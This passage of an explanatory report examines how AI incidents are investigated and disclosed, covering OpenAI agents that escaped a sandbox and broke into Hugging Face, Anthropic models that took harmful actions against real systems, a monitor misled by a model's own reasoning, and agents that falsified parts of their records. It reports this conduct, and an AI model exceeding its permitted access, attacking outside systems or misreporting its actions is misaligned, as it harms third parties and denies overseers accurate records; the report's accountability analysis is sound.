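Anthropic also published little of its evidence for the claim of state sponsorship, a weakness the correction did not address. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, was among those who complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Anthropic had said it was publishing the case to help companies, governments and researchers strengthen their defenses, and a list of server addresses would have helped them do that. It had also notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities, who may have received more evidence than the public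 did.

Indicators might have been less useful than usual here, because the group relied mostly on freely available security tools that look the same whoever runs them. But other companies could still have used them to search their own records for the group's servers and test whether the activity matched a known Chinese operation. Without such checks, readers had to take the attribution on trust. The criticism is a reason to be less sure who sponsored the group, but it is not evidence that Anthropic named the wrong sponsor.

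### Why the first explanations went wrong

Haste is the best-documented cause. Anthropic says its wish to disclose the incidents quickly limited its July analysis and led it to use a search method that missed a batch of transcripts, including those of the fourth incident. It found them in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious. Musk also first commented on Grok within a day of the posts, and xAI took two more days to report its tests. But the evidence that haste caused the mistake is only circumstantial, because nobody at xAI has said so and Musk gave much the same explanation for a different incident in November. Haste explains the error about GTG-1002 even less well, because Anthropic had detected the campaign about two months before it published.

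Missing records explain only some of the revisions. Hugging Face could not have identified OpenAI's agents from its own log. Anthropic had the full transcripts but misread them, and more records of the same kind would not have helped. In the Grok case, the gap in the published prompts limited what outsiders could check, but xAI had its own code history and could presumably have looked at it before Musk posted.

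Anthropic's July account also relied on the model's explanation of itself, and an automatic monitor later made the same mistake. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Similarly, on the evening of July 8, Grok called its posts an error "from an earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact, but xAI later said that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying model. A chatbot has no special access to its developer's change log, so Grok was a poor source for journalists asking what had gone wrong.

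It is hardest to establish that a developer's own interests shaped its first explanation. Blaming manipulative users suited xAI, as it had suited Microsoft after Tay. Blaming the test setup suited Anthropic, which had just contrasted its incidents with those of OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) calls its "bitter rival". A report of an unprecedented AI-run spying campaign draws attention to how powerful the AI is. The evidence of motive is circumstantial in each case, because the company would have the same interest if its explanation were true.

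A revision against the developer's interest deserves somewhat more trust. In its July account, xAI blamed its own code, and in its September assessment, Anthropic blamed its own models. The assessment also included a result favorable to Anthropic. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

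## Who can check a developer's finding?

When Anthropic blamed its own models in September, readers had only the company's account of its own records. Developers usually hold the logs and decide what to publish, and they may have to pay damages or penalties if they were at fault. A finding of an outside attack also makes a developer look like a victim rather than a company that ran a careless test.

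A developer's finding can also change the legal response. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies. He said that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, people would probably call it cyber-espionage, and that an indictment or sanctions would eventually follow. OpenAI instead faces civil claims about its safeguards.

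Governments that accuse a developer have interests too. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office in November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI. California is seeking penalties, so it gains if the court blames managers' decisions rather than an unpredictable machine.

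### Reasons to withhold evidence

Developers also have good reasons to keep evidence private. Logs can contain customers' personal details, or mailboxes that an attacker stole. If the furniture shop's AI developer published the details of the card shared by the thirty fake-review accounts, it might expose somebody whose card had been stolen. If it explained that it had linked the accounts through their shared card, the next group would use a different card for each account.

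Operators often abandon a server after one campaign, so a developer loses little by publishing its address. It would lose much more by revealing a detection method that works against many groups.

OpenAI cited security when it withheld its evidence about people associated with Moonshot. That reason is plausible, but a developer with weak evidence could also give it, and outsiders could not tell the difference. To address this, a developer could show its evidence to someone who agrees to keep it confidential. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of its evidence file on the day it names a culprit. If it later released the file, anyone could check that the file had not changed, but not that it included everything relevant.

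### What outsiders can verify

| Who checks | What they can verify | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with published indicators | Whether the same servers or files appear in their own records | That the developer's suspects used those servers or files |
| Another platform | What the operators did on that platform | How the developer linked its own accounts |
| Other AI developers, through the Frontier Model Forum | Whether they saw similar activity | The first developer's reading of its own logs |
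| A hired forensic firm | What the records it receives show | That the client supplied all the relevant records |
| Independent reviewers | The answers to the questions they agreed to study | Whatever the agreement excludes |
| Government investigators | Records and testimony that they can compel | That the company kept and found everything they asked for |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The public usually can't see these exchanges. A developer checking another's finding would give a more independent opinion if it received the indicators before the conclusion.

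*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 specialists from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits and built the tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the paper's recommendations, and the publisher asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias. The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group and doesn't show that sharing works.

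A forensic firm can examine records more closely than another platform can, but the client pays for the work and usually decides what to ask. Companies often hire these firms through their lawyers, partly to try to keep the report out of a later lawsuit.

Outsiders find it especially hard to check what a developer left out. Suppose a reviewer receives the thirty fake-review accounts and confirms that they share a card and a list of tasks. If the developer has another 300 accounts that share the card but were used for homework, the reviewer has missed the best evidence that a reseller was involved. A reviewer therefore needs to choose some of the records, or at least know how the developer chose them.

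### The terms of the OpenAI review

The outside review of the Hugging Face incident shows how much such terms matter. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on July 29, 2026. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behavior. That question was reasonable, but a finding that the test was at fault would also suit OpenAI.

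| Term | What was agreed or provided |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, after an initial plan for two days |
| Period covered | June 26 to July 13, chosen by OpenAI |
| Data | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Models | No access to the research model that did most of the hacking |
| Money | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
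| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Excluded subjects | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, the extent of the security breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before |

The additional visits led the reviewers to revise their report substantially. They had begun with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board, some of which the reviewers already had.

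In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) objected to the review's limits, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The review officially covered 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, so the criticism is fair in practice. OpenAI said it chose June 26 as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to a shared software service that day. The reviewers could not check this because earlier events were outside their scope.

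Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the reviewers' requests. METR reports that OpenAI provided more data several times when asked. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to the research model either.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and attributed the gap partly to resets of the agents' temporary computers. An unknown share of transcripts also seemed to end early. Neither OpenAI nor METR therefore had a complete record, though this is only weak evidence that OpenAI hid anything.

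OpenAI's power to remove information is harder to assess from outside. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is better than having to trust OpenAI alone.

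METR had reason to be tactful because it depends on good relations with AI companies. It admitted that not wanting to discourage future reviews had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. The $400,000 in model use is a smaller concern because the reviewers used it to analyze OpenAI's data.

The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week and why, but not of whether the week was unusual. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's call for broader investigations.

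### Duties to report an incident

Voluntary reviews depend on the developer admitting that an incident happened. Laws in Europe and the United States require developers to report some incidents, and none of the rules below lets them wait until they have established the full cause.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | How much must be known about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A reasonably likely link to the system |
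| EU code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, and 2 for critical infrastructure | A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after a loss of control or a theft of model weights, catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | That a reportable incident happened |
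| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | That a reportable incident happened |

For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines in days. It also calls for updates while an incident remains unresolved and an analysis of the root cause. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires providers to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

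The European code fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than the American laws do, because a cyberattack can qualify under the code without hurting anybody. It is less clear how it applies to a research model that OpenAI had never released.

In California, developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The absence of deaths and injuries strongly supports that conclusion, but the exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests. It is part of the clause on models that deceive their developers and covers tests designed to provoke that deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Some agents had falsified parts of their own records, but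 their deception would be reportable only if it also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to argue from the small attempts that METR found.

Shorter reporting deadlines would not have revealed the source of the intrusion any sooner. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20. If the reporting period under each rule had begun that day, a report would have been due on July 23 in New York, July 25 under the European code and August 4 in California. OpenAI told the public on July 21, before any of these deadlines.

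### State and federal investigations

Government investigators can demand records that a company would prefer to keep private. In early August, Alabama and 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident and stop internal cybersecurity tests. Their letter cited news reports about the intrusion (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). At that stage the states were relying largely on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and journalists had disclosed.

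On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena and an investigation into what it called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US state probes OpenAI over rogue AI hack* (2026), the 14-page order demanded internal documents and the names of every employee involved in the intrusion or the tests that led to it. The office published its strong conclusion about OpenAI's safeguards before receiving these records. The investigation concerns whether an AI system's attack on another company can violate consumer protection law, and Alabama has not announced a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

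California has gone further. It opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). On November 16, it sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants.

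In the complaint, California says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a fact the METR review could not have established. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to YAC News. The gap is a good reason to require developers to answer questions, but the two totals may count different things, since "loss of control" could cover both a brief escape that harmed nobody and a break-in at another company.

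Legal powers to demand records have limits too. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has tested these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI also said that it had published detailed reports and would keep working with the attorney general. A judge can decide which records OpenAI has to hand over if the case continues, but the public may never see them if the two sides settle.

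The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is investigating more than one AI company. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the investigation on September 30, the day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House. The FTC has since subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency could compare how the two developers investigate and disclose similar incidents, which a review inside one company cannot do.

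All these investigators enforce consumer law or similar rules, so they mainly ask whether a company misled or endangered people. They could win a case without learning why the agents behaved as they did. Kahn wants a regulator that can investigate AI incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. He cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation the way OpenAI limited METR's review. Blumenthal has proposed mandatory independent audits in his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Auditors could inspect a company before anything went wrong, but reconstructing an incident afterwards is a different job. By early December 2026, Congress had not created a federal body to do that job.

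Air-crash investigations are a useful comparison, though manufacturers take part in them in the United States. They supply engineers and data, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigated the 2018 Uber crash, controls the inquiry. The board looks for causes and does not assign legal blame. American law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An AI developer has less reason to be open with a state attorney general, because any record it hands over may become evidence against it. A similar board for AI would give developers more reason to cooperate, but victims would still need the courts to decide who should pay.
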